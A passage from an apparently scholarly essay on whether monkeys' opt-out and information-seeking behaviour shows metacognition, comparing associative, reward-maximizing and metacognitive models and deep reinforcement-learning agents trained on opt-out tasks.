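- behavioral cues, such as the monkey's own hesitation
- rote learning of a response for each type of trial
- surprise at a violated expectation
- response competition
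- a general habit of searching until the answer turns up
- posture, such as leaning toward the remembered place

The monkeys asked to see the answer when their memory was poor, and the results supported memory monitoring but none of the other six explanations. The team concluded that monkeys can use the strength of a memory as a cue for seeking information. This conclusion is close to Crystal and Foote's account of Hampton's earlier monkeys, so the experiment rules out many cues other than memory strength but does not show that a monkey knows its memory is weak.

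### Paying to look

In a field experiment reported in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) varied effort and reward to separate the rival explanations. They tested ten free-ranging monkeys with four tubes, one of which held food. On obvious trials the experimenter put her fingers only into the tube with the food. On ambiguous trials she put them into all four. A monkey could look inside the tubes before choosing one, and the experimenters changed the height of the apparatus to make looking easier or harder. The food was either a peanut, which the monkeys preferred, or a piece of sweet potato or carrot. Each monkey had 12 trials in each of the eight combinations of trial type, height and food.

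The monkeys looked more on ambiguous trials than on trials where they already knew where the food was. When looking took more effort, most of them cut back only on the trials where they knew, and none looked less when the food was a peanut. Two explanations don't fit these results. If the monkeys had learned to look after certain movements by the experimenter, extra effort and better food should have had no effect, or the same effect on both kinds of trial. If looking and grabbing competed, a peanut in a known tube should have made them grab sooner.

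A calculation of expected value predicts much of this pattern. If the monkey would find the food with probability p without looking, and the food is worth R, a look is worth taking when

(1 − p) × R > the cost of looking.

On an ambiguous trial with four tubes, p is 0.25, so the monkey should look unless the effort of looking exceeds 0.75R. On an obvious trial, p might be about 0.8, the success rate the monkeys had to reach in training, and the limit is 0.2R. Raising the effort from 0.1R to 0.4R would therefore stop the monkey from looking on obvious trials but not on ambiguous ones. This calculation requires a first-order estimate of where the food is, but no estimate of what the monkey knows.

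Another possible explanation is that monkeys simply like looking at food, which Subias and colleagues examined in a follow-up with a single tube. The monkeys had nothing to find out, but they still looked inside, and they looked more when the food was better. However, they looked more often with four tubes, and the monkeys that had looked unnecessarily most often in that task looked least at the single tube. Enjoyment therefore can't explain all the unnecessary looking.

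Payoffs also explain much of the result of an experiment that Englund and Beran cite as evidence of monitoring. Monkeys banked one token for each correct classification and lost the whole bank after an error, but could cash out at any time. If a monkey has n tokens banked and classifies correctly with probability p, then, ignoring later trials, classifying is worth p(n + 1) tokens and cashing out is worth n. The monkey should cash out when p is below n / (n + 1), which is 50 percent with one token and 90 percent with nine. The monkeys cashed out over a wider range of boxes when they had more to lose. This shows that they combined the stakes with the difficulty of the box, as a reward maximizer would.

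### A consensus with gaps

In their 2024 review of the primate studies, Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain the behavior, but they also say that no method completely rules out explanations without metacognition. Opt-out tests need long training, during which animals may learn cues. Most tube tasks do not rule out response competition. Having animals bet before or after a test removes that competition, but they may still associate other cues with winning.

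Englund and Beran go further, saying the research shows conclusively that associative learning alone is not responsible. Crystal was still unconvinced in 2019 and wanted researchers to treat the 2008 models and Le Pelley's as tests that any new claim of metacognition must pass.

Each associative reply is reasonable on its own, but each needs a different assumption: response time for transferred bets, indifference to timeouts for capuchins, a loss of value under memory load, and a rule about vivid pictures for the contrast illusion. The models explain less as modelers add more of these assumptions after seeing the results. The metacognitive account has a similar weakness, because saying that a monkey monitored its uncertainty does not predict how many trials it will decline or explain why most capuchins hardly ever decline one.

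Subias and colleagues recommend giving the same animals several kinds of test, switching between tasks within a session, and comparing the results with computational models. They warn that an animal may use a different strategy in each task, so success on all of them may have more than one cause. A demanding test of the associative models would be to estimate an animal's sensitivity to errors, delay and risk in one task, then use the same estimates to predict its opt-outs and bets in the other tasks.

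## Does a good fit show that the animal is only an associative learner?

Modelers have mostly adjusted a model until it matches an animal's responses in a single task, which is easier than predicting behavior in one task from measurements in another. Many researchers have then taken the match as evidence about the animal's mind. In their 2015 article on formal models, Smith and colleagues report that reviewers recommended rejecting papers on animal metacognition because of how the modeling turned out. One distinguished colleague told them that seeing associative models reproduce the opt-out pattern had been a conversion experience. They argue that good fits, including those Smith's own group published in 2008, should have none of this influence.

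### Two models of one monkey

The data came from Murph, a rhesus macaque that did about 3,000 trials of the sparse-dense task, with feedback after every answer. The task had 60 levels of density, and the boundary fell between levels 30 and 31. Smith and colleagues had 180 proportions to fit, one for each response ("sparse", "dense" or opting out) at each level.

Their "associative" model is the avoidance model from 2008, in which answers weaken as errors accumulate. Their "metacognitive" model has the monkey opt out whenever his impression falls between two criteria, as in Simulation 2. Both models assume noisy impressions and have two free parameters.

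| Model | Best-fitting values | Total squared error | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Associative" | Steepness 0.101, opt-out strength 0.108 | 0.202 | 1.9 points |
| "Metacognitive" | Criteria at levels 27.1 and 34.2 | 0.126 | 1.4 points |

The metacognitive model fit somewhat better, though Smith and colleagues conclude only that it fits at least as well as the other model. Their caution is sensible because proportions based on few trials vary a good deal by chance, and Murph had only about 50 trials at each level if he saw every level equally often. By a rough calculation, even a perfect model would have a total squared error of about 0.2, so neither model had much room to improve.

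### Three regions on one scale

The group then fitted the models to each other. When fitted to the associative model's predictions, the metacognitive model had an average error of 0.13 percentage points, less than a tenth of its average error when fitted to the monkey's data.

In a second comparison, the group used the metacognitive model to simulate 17 observers. The first had both criteria at level 30 and never opted out. Each subsequent observer had its criteria one level farther out on each side, up to levels 14 and 46. The group fitted the associative model to all 17 and plotted the associative model's opt-out strength against the distance between the criteria. The points followed an S-shaped curve, with a simple logistic function explaining 99.93 percent of the variance.

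The models agree so closely because both divide the scale of impressions into three regions. The metacognitive model sets the two boundaries directly, while in the associative model they fall where its curves cross. When the boundaries match, the models make the same predictions.

The S shape also has a simple explanation. At the edge of the opt-out region, answering and opting out are equally strong, so the opt-out strength equals e^(−steepness × error rate), where the error rate is the percentage of errors at that edge. The table assumes a steepness of 0.1 and a perceptual error of 5 levels.

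| Width of opt-out region | Error rate at its edge | Opt-out strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 levels | 50% | 0.007 |
| 8 levels | 21% | 0.12 |
| 16 levels | 5.5% | 0.58 |
| 24 levels | 0.8% | 0.92 |
| 32 levels | 0.07% | 0.99 |

An animal that declines more boxes can be described as finding opting out more attractive, as in the associative model, or as wanting to be surer before it answers, as in the metacognitive model. Its response rates can't show which description is right.

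The equivalence is a little narrower than Smith and colleagues suggest. Each of the 17 observers had criteria equally far from level 30. The associative model's two parameters both control the width of the opt-out region, which stays centered on the boundary if errors are equally common on both sides. The metacognitive model can also shift the region sideways. The associative model could not fit an observer with criteria at levels 20 and 32 unless a modeler gave "sparse" and "dense" different steepness values. That change is easy to make, but without it the metacognitive model was more flexible, even though both models had two parameters.

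### The umbrella and the rain

Smith and colleagues accuse associative modelers of a logical error known as affirming the consequent. They say the modelers start from the premise that an associative model will fit if the monkey is an associative learner, then wrongly conclude from a good fit that the monkey is one. They compare this to inferring rain from an umbrella, when its owner may only be avoiding the sun.

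Taken literally, this objection would exclude a lot of ordinary scientific evidence, because scientists often gain confidence in a theory when its predictions come true. What matters is how much better the theory predicts the data than its rivals do. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | associative) / P(data | metacognitive)

When two models predict the same response rates, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A researcher who thought associative learning was three times as likely as metacognition before seeing Murph's results should still think so afterward. Smith and colleagues are therefore right about this task, although their logical argument is too broad.

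The modelers have made two claims, and the argument weakens only the stronger one. Jozefowiez and colleagues wrote that because their model meets both criteria for metacognition without having any, Occam's razor "almost compels" the conclusion that animals may lack it too. The model's fit adds no support for that conclusion beyond what Occam's razor already provides. They also made the weaker claim that the opt-out pattern does not require metacognition, and one working model without metacognition is enough to establish that.

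The 2015 result even strengthens the weaker claim, because both models produce Murph's pattern without metarepresentation. The criteria in the so-called metacognitive model are two points on a scale of pixel density, and nothing in the model represents the monkey's own state of mind.

A bad fit can be more informative than a good one. Smith and colleagues give an example from research on categories. According to exemplar theory, an animal stores every example of a category separately and accepts a new item if it is similar enough to the stored ones. A perfectly typical item can't be close to all of them, so the animal should accept it at somewhat less than the maximum rate. One macaque accepted the most typical items at the maximum rate, and the exemplar model's predictions were consistently off by 10 percentage points. The model could fail because it was based on a specific claim about how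 the animal's memory is organized.

The avoidance model also fit poorly for the monkey that got deferred feedback. But it would be inconsistent to dismiss good fits and then treat this bad fit as evidence against associative learning in general.

### Does simplicity break the tie?

If the data don't change the odds that an animal is only an associative learner, a researcher's conclusion depends on the odds they started with. Smith and colleagues argue that those starting odds shouldn't favor associative learning. They complain that its supporters have proposed stimulus avoidance, reward history, reward maximization and response speed in turn, as experiments ruled out earlier explanations. They argue that a single system for monitoring uncertainty could explain behavior in perception, memory, timing and foraging tasks.

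This argument has some merit, because the associative replies to the animal experiments needed many separate assumptions. But the single system seems simple partly because nobody has specified how it measures uncertainty about a tone, a box of pixels and a faded memory. The behavioral economic model also has one rule for every task, but it needed extra details to handle memory.

Smith and colleagues also return to their argument that people and monkeys should be explained in the same way. Jozefowiez and colleagues are willing to do this, but they suggest that if a model without metacognition explains the monkeys' behavior, it might explain the people's as well. They point out that people's feeling of knowing an answer depends on whether they can retrieve cues associated with it, as simple associative learning would predict.

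Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, takes a position between these two. She argues that associative learning is a serious candidate explanation for any intelligent behavior in animals, but that it should not be preferred by default, because attempts to justify Morgan's canon by appealing to evolution or simplicity have failed. Researchers have to state both explanations in enough detail that they predict different things.

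Heyes gives the example of an experiment in which chimpanzees chose between tokens of two colors. One color brought a slice of banana to the chooser only, and the other brought a slice each to the chooser and a partner next door. The chimpanzees favored the second color, but chose at random when they had no partner. The experimenters concluded that chimpanzees are capable of prosocial choice. Heyes noticed that the banana came in noisy paper. The chimpanzees may have learned to like the rustling because it always preceded their own treat, and then favored the second color because they heard the rustling twice when a partner was also fed. This explanation is specific enough to test, for instance by using a silent wrapper. An associative explanation of opting out should be equally specific about the cue.

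### Models that keep learning

The equivalence applies to animals whose criteria or response strengths stay fixed. Le Pelley's model updates its values after each outcome, so it also predicts how behavior changes from one trial to the next.

The five-register learner described earlier shows the difference. In its middle register, "sparse", "dense" and opting out all have a value of 0, so it chooses each a third of the time. Suppose it answers "sparse" and then sees another box that gives the same impression. With a learning rate of 0.5, its next choice depends on what happened:

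| Outcome of answering "sparse" | "Sparse" next time | "Dense" next time | Opts out next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Food | 79% | 11% | 11% |

An animal with fixed criteria would behave the same way after either outcome. An animal that became more cautious after any mistake would opt out more and give both answers less often, whereas this learner switches from "sparse" to "dense" as readily as it switches to opting out. These differences would be lost in averages over thousands of trials but could be visible in the order of Murph's 3,000 trials.

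Learning models also predict how the opt-out pattern develops. If all its values start at 0, the five-register learner at first opts out equally often on all boxes. It then stops opting out on the easy boxes as the correct answers there gain value, while its average opt-out rate in the middle changes much less. The avoidance model, if it had to build up its record of errors, would do nearly the reverse and start opting out in the middle as mistakes accumulated. Records from early training could therefore distinguish two associative models that look identical after training.

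A supporter of metacognition could also write a learning model, with criteria that shift after feedback. If its rules were flexible enough, it might again make the same predictions as the register learner. But until someone specifies those rules, the metacognitive account makes no definite prediction about what a monkey does after a timeout.

The behavioral economic model doesn't learn from trial to trial, but it too makes testable predictions. It derives its cutoffs from the payoffs, so changing the food or the timeout should move them by a predictable amount. Its first version didn't fit the finding that monkeys declined more tests after longer waits.

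### The case for a computable theory

Jozefowiez and colleagues argued in 2009 that metacognition is not an explanation: "No process is proposed, no computable theory offered." In their view, researchers define it by analogy with human experience and by exclusion, as whatever reinforcement can't explain. They compared this to treating a gap in evolutionary theory as proof of intelligent design. They thought a convincing case for metacognition would need a model that includes it and explains the data better than models without it, and they knew of no such model.

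The 2015 metacognitive model doesn't meet this demand, although it is computable and fits Murph's data slightly better. It uses two cutoffs on a density scale, which is not what most people mean by knowing that one doesn't know. A more serious candidate might turn every impression, of density or line length, into an estimated chance of being right, then apply one cutoff to that estimate in all tasks.

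Such a model would make a risky prediction about a monkey that knows both tasks. If the experimenter doubles the timeout for errors about density only, and the monkey responds by raising a single shared cutoff, it should immediately decline more line trials as well. A learner that stores separate values for densities and lines should become more cautious only about densities. An increase in declined line trials would favor a common estimate of success, though the monkey might also decline more of them because longer timeouts made it dislike the whole session.

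Hampton, in *Focusing the uncertainty about nonhuman metacognition*, is less worried about the missing theory. He observes that learning and perception are also hard to define precisely, yet research on them has progressed. A broad definition based on function can bring related findings together while experimenters look for the mechanisms. That is a reasonable way to organize a young field, but such a definition doesn't predict numbers, so it can't compete with a model that does. Hampton and the modelers agree that researchers should study how animals perform these tasks and spend less effort on new criteria for metacognition.

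### How much does "associative" cover?

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "associative". Jozefowiez and colleagues use it very broadly. They argue that opt-out tasks are discrimination tasks, so any account of them will have the animal associate reward for a response with particular stimulus values. Le Pelley likewise calls his reinforcement-learning model associative.

If "stimulus values" can include the values of internal stimuli, an animal that learned to opt out whenever it felt unsure would count as an associative learner. The claim that monkeys are associative learners would then be nearly impossible to refute and would no longer conflict with the claim that they monitor their uncertainty, so Smith's complaint is fair.

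He responded in 2018 by proposing, with Barbara Church, to reserve the term mainly for the gradual linking of concrete stimuli to responses by immediate reward. Under that definition, the term would not cover a monkey that declines a test because of a faint memory, or one that learns from feedback at the end of a block.

*Dissociable learning processes, associative theory, and testimonial reviews* (2019), which Le Pelley co-wrote, welcomes a clear definition but suggests that this one may be "unnecessarily restrictive". One counterexample is conditioned taste aversion, in which an animal avoids the taste of a food that it ate before falling ill. The illness can come hours after the meal, so Smith and Church's account implies that this learning should be explicit, yet it can be implicit. Another is a category task that Smith and Church treat as implicit, although people readily report using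 explicit strategies in it. If these examples are correct, the timing of reward does not reliably show which kind of learning is involved.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, the core of associationism does not depend on several ideas that usually accompany it, including behaviorism, doubts about mental representations and the view that learning is gradual. An associationist can therefore accept that a monkey represents a picture it saw earlier, or that it learns a new problem in one trial. Evidence for either ability refutes particular associative models but not associationism itself.

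### Which cue controls the response?

Basile and Hampton (2014), in *Metacognition as discrimination*, offer a way to avoid the argument over labels by treating metacognition as a discrimination problem. They propose studying it with the methods of comparative psychophysics, which measures how animals' responses vary with the properties of stimuli. They agree with much of the Smith group's criticism of associative models, but doubt that the group's alternative helps to specify a mechanism.

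An experimenter who wants to know whether a pigeon is responding to the color or the brightness of a light varies one and holds the other constant. The same method works for opting out. Suppose a monkey studies a picture for a short or a long time, then waits 5 or 20 seconds before deciding whether to take a memory test. With invented figures for its accuracy on forced trials, the two most obvious cues predict different behavior:

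| Study time | Wait | Accuracy when forced | Opt-outs if the wait is the cue | Opt-outs if memory strength is the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5 seconds | 90% | Few | Few |
| Short | 5 seconds | 75% | Few | Some |
| Long | 20 seconds | 75% | Many | Some |
| Short | 20 seconds | 60% | Many | Many |

The middle rows are the informative ones because the monkey is equally accurate in both but has waited for different lengths of time. The experiment would still need to control for study time, which the monkey might also use as a cue. Basile, Hampton and their colleagues used this general strategy in 2015 to compare seven explanations.

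The approach suits both camps, since Jozefowiez and colleagues also wanted to know what information the animal uses. But if the monkey's behavior matched the last column, the two camps could still describe the same sequence of events differently. An associative modeler could treat the weak memory trace as a stimulus like any other, much as Crystal and Foote did. A supporter of metacognition could say that a monkey whose choices depend on the state of its own memory is monitoring its memory.

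Hampton accepts that overlap. He distinguishes public cues, which an observer could also detect, from private ones such as the strength or vividness of a memory. Metacognition based on private cues might use mostly the same mechanisms as other behavior, in which case calling it "higher" cognition would be misleading. He also asks whether models of competing responses refute metacognition or explain how some of it works. If metacognition means only that private states control behavior, these models could well explain it.

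Carruthers sets a stricter standard. A person might explain a choice by saying, "If I could recall what was on the screen, I took the test." That report is about memory, but the rule that produced the choice could have been about the screen, such as "take the test only if the picture was a bird". The person would then take the test when a sufficiently vivid image of the bird came to mind and opt out otherwise. The memory controls the choice, but the person doesn't have to represent it as a memory.

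Research on social behavior offers a parallel. *Submetacognition* (2026), a conference abstract on the dispute between associative and non-associative explanations, begins from Heyes's idea of submentalizing. On her account, a subordinate ape can lead a dominant one to worse food without representing what the dominant ape believes. Similarly, a monkey could respond appropriately to a weak memory without representing that it has forgotten.

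Finding the cue that controls opting out therefore wouldn't show whether the animal represents that cue as a state of its own mind. Carruthers suggests testing people who have difficulty representing mental states, as some people with autism or schizophrenia do. If opting out needs only attention and working memory, they should still decline the right trials, but their explicit judgments of their own uncertainty should match their performance less well. He knew of no such test in 2014.

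## Would deep reinforcement-learning agents opt out as monkeys do?

Researchers can read the activity of every unit in an artificial neural network and control every training trial, whereas they can record only a small sample of a monkey's neurons and rarely know everything the monkey learned before an experiment. Networks are therefore useful for testing whether reward alone can produce opt-outs and for finding which internal signal controls them.

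Designers chose the response strengths, the cutoffs or the five registers for the simulated learners described so far. In deep reinforcement learning, an agent also learns from reward, but a multilayer neural network forms its own representation of the stimulus. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, count a 2017 study by Song, Yang and Wang among the first to apply the method to tasks from neuroscience. One of the tasks in that study included an opt-out.

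### A sure option after the moving dots

*Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2017) bases its opt-out task on a monkey experiment by Kiani and Shadlen (2009). A monkey watches a patch of dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the rest move at random. The share that moves together is called the coherence. After a delay, the monkey reports the direction with an eye movement. On a random half of the trials, a third target appears during the delay. This is the sure option, which always earns a reward, but a smaller one than a correct answer.

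The network received noisy numbers for "left" and "right" in place of the dots. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, 0.7 for the sure option, and −1 for responding before the signal to answer. The network had no information about whether a trial would include the sure option until midway through the delay after the motion, so it had to judge the motion on every trial.

The sure option is worth more than a guess, which earns 0.5 on average, so the network doesn't need to be risk-averse to take it. An agent that maximizes its average reward should opt out whenever its chance of being correct is below 70 percent. Foote and Crystal's rats, by contrast, got three pellets for declining, which was no more than a guess earned on average.

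The trained network took the sure option more often when the coherence was low or the motion was brief. It was also more accurate when it turned down the sure option than when it had no sure option. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports the same two effects in two monkeys that did the task.

The network matches the monkeys in the direction of the effects, but Song and colleagues did not fit its response rates to theirs. The training procedure set the network's overall opt-out rate, because training ended when the network reached a target accuracy and accepted the sure option 40 to 50 percent of the time. This criterion did not require the network to opt out more on hard trials, so the fact that it did is informative.

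The network also resembled the monkeys internally. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review, describes neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex whose firing builds up with the evidence for one direction. In the network, an example unit was very active when the network chose one direction, much less active when it chose the other, and in between when it opted out. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that parietal neurons involved in accumulating evidence also carry information about whether the coming choice will be correct. So in both the network and the monkeys, the signal used to choose a direction also carries information about accuracy.

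### Why difficulty is not enough

An agent can do better on this task than by following a rule about stimuli, such as "take the sure option when the motion is weak". An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that when motion is weak, the agent's total evidence is positive for "right" and negative for "left". The total averages 0.5 when the dots move right and −0.5 when they move left, with bell-shaped errors that have a standard deviation of 1.

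If both directions are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that "right" is correct after a total of x:

1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This reaches 70 percent when x is about 0.85. The best policy is therefore to answer when the total is above 0.85 or below −0.85, and to opt out otherwise.

| Policy for weak motion | Opts out | Accuracy when it answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0% | 69% | 0.69 |
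| Always opt out | 100% | none | 0.70 |
| Opt out when the total is between −0.85 and 0.85 | 55% | 80% | 0.75 |

The motion is equally weak in every row, so an agent that responded only to motion strength could earn at most 0.70. The agent in the last row earns more because the evidence happens to be clearer on some trials than others.

Song and colleagues say that the free-choice advantage is taken as a sign that monkeys and networks both rely on an internal sense of uncertainty. In the example, that sense is just a total close to zero. This total plays the same role as a noise that seems close to the boundary in the 2008 simulations, and it is still evidence about the dots. Unlike those simulations, Song and colleagues' network had no preset opt-out strength or cutoff, and it learned from the payoffs to opt out selectively.

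### The part that predicts reward

The model has two recurrent networks, meaning that the units in each feed back into one another, so their activity can carry information forward in time. The decision network receives the evidence and assigns a probability to each available action. The value network receives the decision network's activity and the actions it selected, and predicts the reward still to come on that trial.

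Learning follows an algorithm called REINFORCE. Each action changes the decision network's connections in proportion to

(direction that makes the action more likely) × (reward received − reward predicted)

The second factor is a prediction error, like the one in the five-register learner, but it directly changes the probabilities of actions instead of updating a stored value for each response.

Suppose the evidence is weak, an answer would be correct 60 percent of the time, and the value network predicts 0.65 whatever the decision network does. Taking the sure option then produces an error of 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05, so the network becomes slightly more likely to take it again. A correct answer produces an error of 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65, which average out to

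0.6 × 0.35 − 0.4 × 0.65 = −0.05.

Over many trials, the agent becomes less likely to answer after such evidence and more likely to opt out. If the evidence were strong enough for 90 percent of answers to be correct, the same rule would favor answering.

The value network is the part of this system that looks most like a monitor. In a version of the task without a sure option, its reward prediction was the same on every trial before the motion began, and then depended on the strength of the evidence. Strong evidence led to a high prediction whether it favored "left" or "right". The network had in effect learned to take the absolute value of the evidence, which is close to a confidence judgment.

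But the value network doesn't affect what the decision network does during a trial. If an experimenter deleted it after training, the decision network would opt out exactly as before. Song and colleagues describe it as essential for learning the task but not for performing it.

Even "essential" is slightly too strong, because they also report that learning sometimes succeeds without a value network, though much less reliably. The example shows why. If the prediction were always zero, the average error would be 0.7 for the sure option and 0.6 for answering. Opting out would still be favored, but the large errors on every trial would make learning slower and noisier.

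Song and colleagues compare the value network to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Inactivating this region in animals can impair their reports of confidence without making their decisions less accurate, which fits the model if those reports come from the value network. In the opt-out task, however, the decision network chooses the sure option, so the model as built predicts that inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex would not impair a trained animal's opt-outs. That prediction seems to conflict with the experiments in which deactivating frontal areas made monkeys worse at judging their own memory.

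### Learning the opt-outs from examples

A network can show the same pattern without being trained to maximize reward. In *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making*, Zhang, Cheng and Yang (2020) trained a network of 128 recurrent units to predict the next event in a sequence of stimuli, actions and rewards, much as a language model learns to predict text. In testing, they used its prediction of the next action as its choice.

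After 750,000 training trials, the network took the sure option more often when the motion was weak or brief, and it was more accurate when it could have opted out but answered. The units that distinguished left from right again had intermediate activity on opt-out trials.

The training sequences explain this result. Zhang and colleagues generated them with a hand-written rule that adds up the evidence over time, chooses a direction if the total is far enough from zero, and otherwise takes the sure option. The cutoff rises with elapsed time, from 7.5 after one time step to 25 after eight. Jozefowiez and colleagues had to add elapsed time to their memory model for a similar reason.

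This rule already produces the pattern. With the noise that Zhang and colleagues used, it selects the sure option on about 66 percent of the briefest trials with no coherent motion and about 25 percent of those with 12.8 percent coherence. The network had to learn to apply the rule to noisy input, but it did not have to discover that opting out is worthwhile on hard trials.

Zhang and colleagues present the task as a test of whether their framework can support metacognition. By that standard, the hand-written rule would also qualify, even though it only compares a total with a cutoff. The comparison with Song and colleagues' network is more useful. One network learned to opt out by receiving rewards and the other by training on examples, but an observer who saw only their responses would have trouble telling which was which.

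Recordings from inside the networks might not settle the matter either. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the payoffs of two options reversed from time to time. The network's activity closely tracked the values that a reinforcement-learning model would assign to the options, even though the network had been trained only on prediction. Neuroscientists often treat such signals in the brain as evidence that an animal learns by reinforcement, and this result weakens that inference.

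### Agents that see pixels

Both networks received their evidence as ready-made numbers. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) instead trained agents on images and gave them an opt-out. Each image showed a striped patch tilted 5 degrees left or right, with varying contrast and visual noise. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and an error earned nothing.

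The reward for opting out started at 0.5 and then tracked the agent's recent accuracy, up to a maximum of 0.75. Without this adjustment, an agent that was still guessing early in training could have settled into opting out every time, a problem that people who train animals may recognize.

Webb and colleagues then compared two sets of images on which the agents were equally accurate. One set had high contrast and a lot of noise, and the other had low contrast and little noise. The agents opted out less on the high-contrast images. People and animals show the same bias in similar experiments.

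Ferrigno and colleagues thought that an associative learner would not show the contrast illusion they found in monkeys, but Webb and colleagues present reward-trained agents that show a bias of this kind.

They also found a possible source of the bias, using related networks that classified handwritten digits and estimated their own chance of being correct. The bias was about five times its usual size when only contrast varied during training, and it reversed when only noise varied. The networks had learned which image features predicted accuracy in training and continued to use them in a test where they were misleading. Ferrigno's monkeys could have done the same, but they learned their task with drawings of a single shade, so they would have had to learn the link between contrast and accuracy elsewhere.

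In the digit networks, as in Song and colleagues' value network, the confidence signal was close to the absolute value of the decision signal. The decision signal's sign indicated the choice, and its size indicated confidence. These networks needed no separate process to evaluate the decision and estimate its accuracy.

Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, showed their agents a 55-by-55-pixel video of the moving dots. Some agents chose "left", "right" or "wait" at every step, while others had to move a simulated arm to one of two targets. No agent had a sure option, so the experiment does not show whether they would opt out. Wispinski and colleagues looked for signs of confidence in the critic, which, like the value network in the earlier model, predicts future reward.

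Just before the arm touched a target, the critic predicted more reward on easy trials than on hard ones. This pattern closely matched the confidence ratings of 13 people who did a similar reaching task. Part of the match comes from the training, in which correct answers earned 1 and errors nothing, so a critic that learned to predict reward also learned to predict accuracy. Almost any good predictor of accuracy will give higher values when motion is strong, as people's ratings do. Comparing correct answers with errors at the same coherence would be a more demanding test, because people's ratings and the critics' predictions could differ there.

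The actor, an output separate from the critic, selects the agent's actions. If Wispinski and colleagues added a third target worth 0.7 and continued training, the actor would have to learn when to choose it. The information it needs should be available, because the actor and the critic share most of the network, but no one has done the experiment.

The agents that made discrete choices were correct on 93.3 percent of trials. A hand-built model that used only a single time step of motion reached 80.3 percent, so the agents must have combined evidence over time or waited for an especially clear moment. Activity in most units of the recurrent layer built up gradually, and faster for stronger motion, which suggests that the agents combined evidence.

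Agents without the recurrent layer learned faster, also exceeded 80.3 percent, and made similar choices with similar response times. But the activity of their units changed only on the last step before a response, rather than building up gradually. This suggests that these agents waited for one extreme sample and acted on it. Wispinski and colleagues conclude that recurrence is necessary for decisions to work as they do in primates.

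This is the clearest case so far in which two known mechanisms produce nearly the same behavior. It also suggests that the timing of the sure option matters. In the monkeys' task, the sure option appears after the dots have gone, so an agent that retains nothing from earlier frames would have no basis for deciding whether to take it. If the option appeared while the dots were still moving, an experimenter might not be able to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

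The agents with arms sometimes changed direction partway through a reach, and these changes corrected mistakes somewhat more often than they introduced new ones. The dots kept moving during the reach, so new evidence from them would be enough to explain this pattern, though in a person it might look like catching one's own error.

### Transfer without further training

All these agents learned a single task, but some of the best evidence from monkeys involves transfer to new tasks. Transfer is hard to explain if a learner stores a separate value for each stimulus, but not all reinforcement learners do.

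In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent agents on long series of related tasks. At each step, an agent's input included its previous action and the resulting reward. After training, Wang and colleagues froze the connection weights, so the agent could adapt to a new task only through changes in its units' activity.

One series was adapted from the psychologist Harry Harlow's 1949 experiment with monkeys. Each episode had two images, one of which always earned a reward. The test used images that the agents had never seen. Successfully trained agents guessed on the first trial and then chose the rewarded image on every later trial, whether or not the guess had been right. Even with the best design, only 43 percent of training runs reached that level.

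The test proposed earlier for the two-shape problems was whether a monkey that guesses wrong then switches to the other shape or opts out. Wang and colleagues' agents switch. If monkeys do too, this would count against the simple rule, but they could still have learned to switch through reinforcement learning on earlier problems.

Another task resembles asking for a hint. In each episode, the agent chooses five times among 11 options. Nine options pay 1 and one pays 5, and the one that pays 5 changes between episodes. The last option pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals where the 5 is. The trained agents chose this option first and then took the 5 four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the other options one by one until the 5 turned up would earn about 11. The agents had learned to give up immediate reward for information without being trained to judge what they knew.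 However, they lacked the same information at the start of every episode, so a fixed habit of choosing the hint first would have produced the same behavior.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) compares agents trained on many related tasks with ideal agents, which make the best possible use of what they have observed so far. In prediction tasks and two-option gambles, the trained agents behaved almost identically to the ideal ones. An agent trained on many opt-out tasks might therefore come close to the best opt-out policy for a new task of the same kind after only a few trials.

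So transfer is good evidence against a learner with a fixed list of stimuli, but much weaker evidence against reinforcement learning in general. Laboratory monkeys have often done many earlier tests, and a monkey that has already bet on the lengths of lines, the sizes of circles and the numbers of dots may have learned what such tests have in common. Transfer is stronger evidence when the new test is unlike anything the monkey has done before.

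When Wang and colleagues trained agents on pairs of options whose payoffs were linked, the agents did worse on pairs with independent payoffs because they kept relying on the link. Animals could be tested for a similar limit. If an animal's transfer depends on regularities in its training, it should make predictable mistakes when an experimenter breaks those regularities.

A supporter of metacognition could reply that an agent succeeds across many tasks because it has learned to estimate its own chance of success. These experiments don't rule this out. They show only that such an estimate, if the agent has one, can be learned from reward.

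Zhang and colleagues suggest disturbing an animal's neural activity between trials to find out where it stores what it has learned about a new task. The disturbance should disrupt the animal's adaptation if the information is in the ongoing activity of its neurons, as in these frozen networks, but should do less harm if the animal has stored it by changing the connections between neurons.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

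Apparently nobody has trained a deep agent on the monkeys' sparse-dense task and then tested it with deferred feedback, transfer or a memory load. The closest agents, from Song and colleagues and Webb and colleagues, had a real opt-out but learned one task with a reward on every trial. The experiment would be fairly easy to do and would show which of the monkey results a reward-trained network can reproduce.

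The experiment would need three kinds of recurrent agent. One would learn only the density task. Another would learn many classification tasks, all with an opt-out. A third would have the same varied training plus an additional network that predicts whether the agent's answer will be correct and passes this prediction to the decision network. Unlike the value network in Song and colleagues' model, this predictor would affect the agent's choices. In every task, a correct answer would earn 1, an error would lose more than 1, and opting out would earn nothing.

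The table gives the most likely results if each agent works as designed.

| Test | Density task only | Many tasks | Many tasks, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback withheld after training | Declines boxes near its own boundary | Same | Same |
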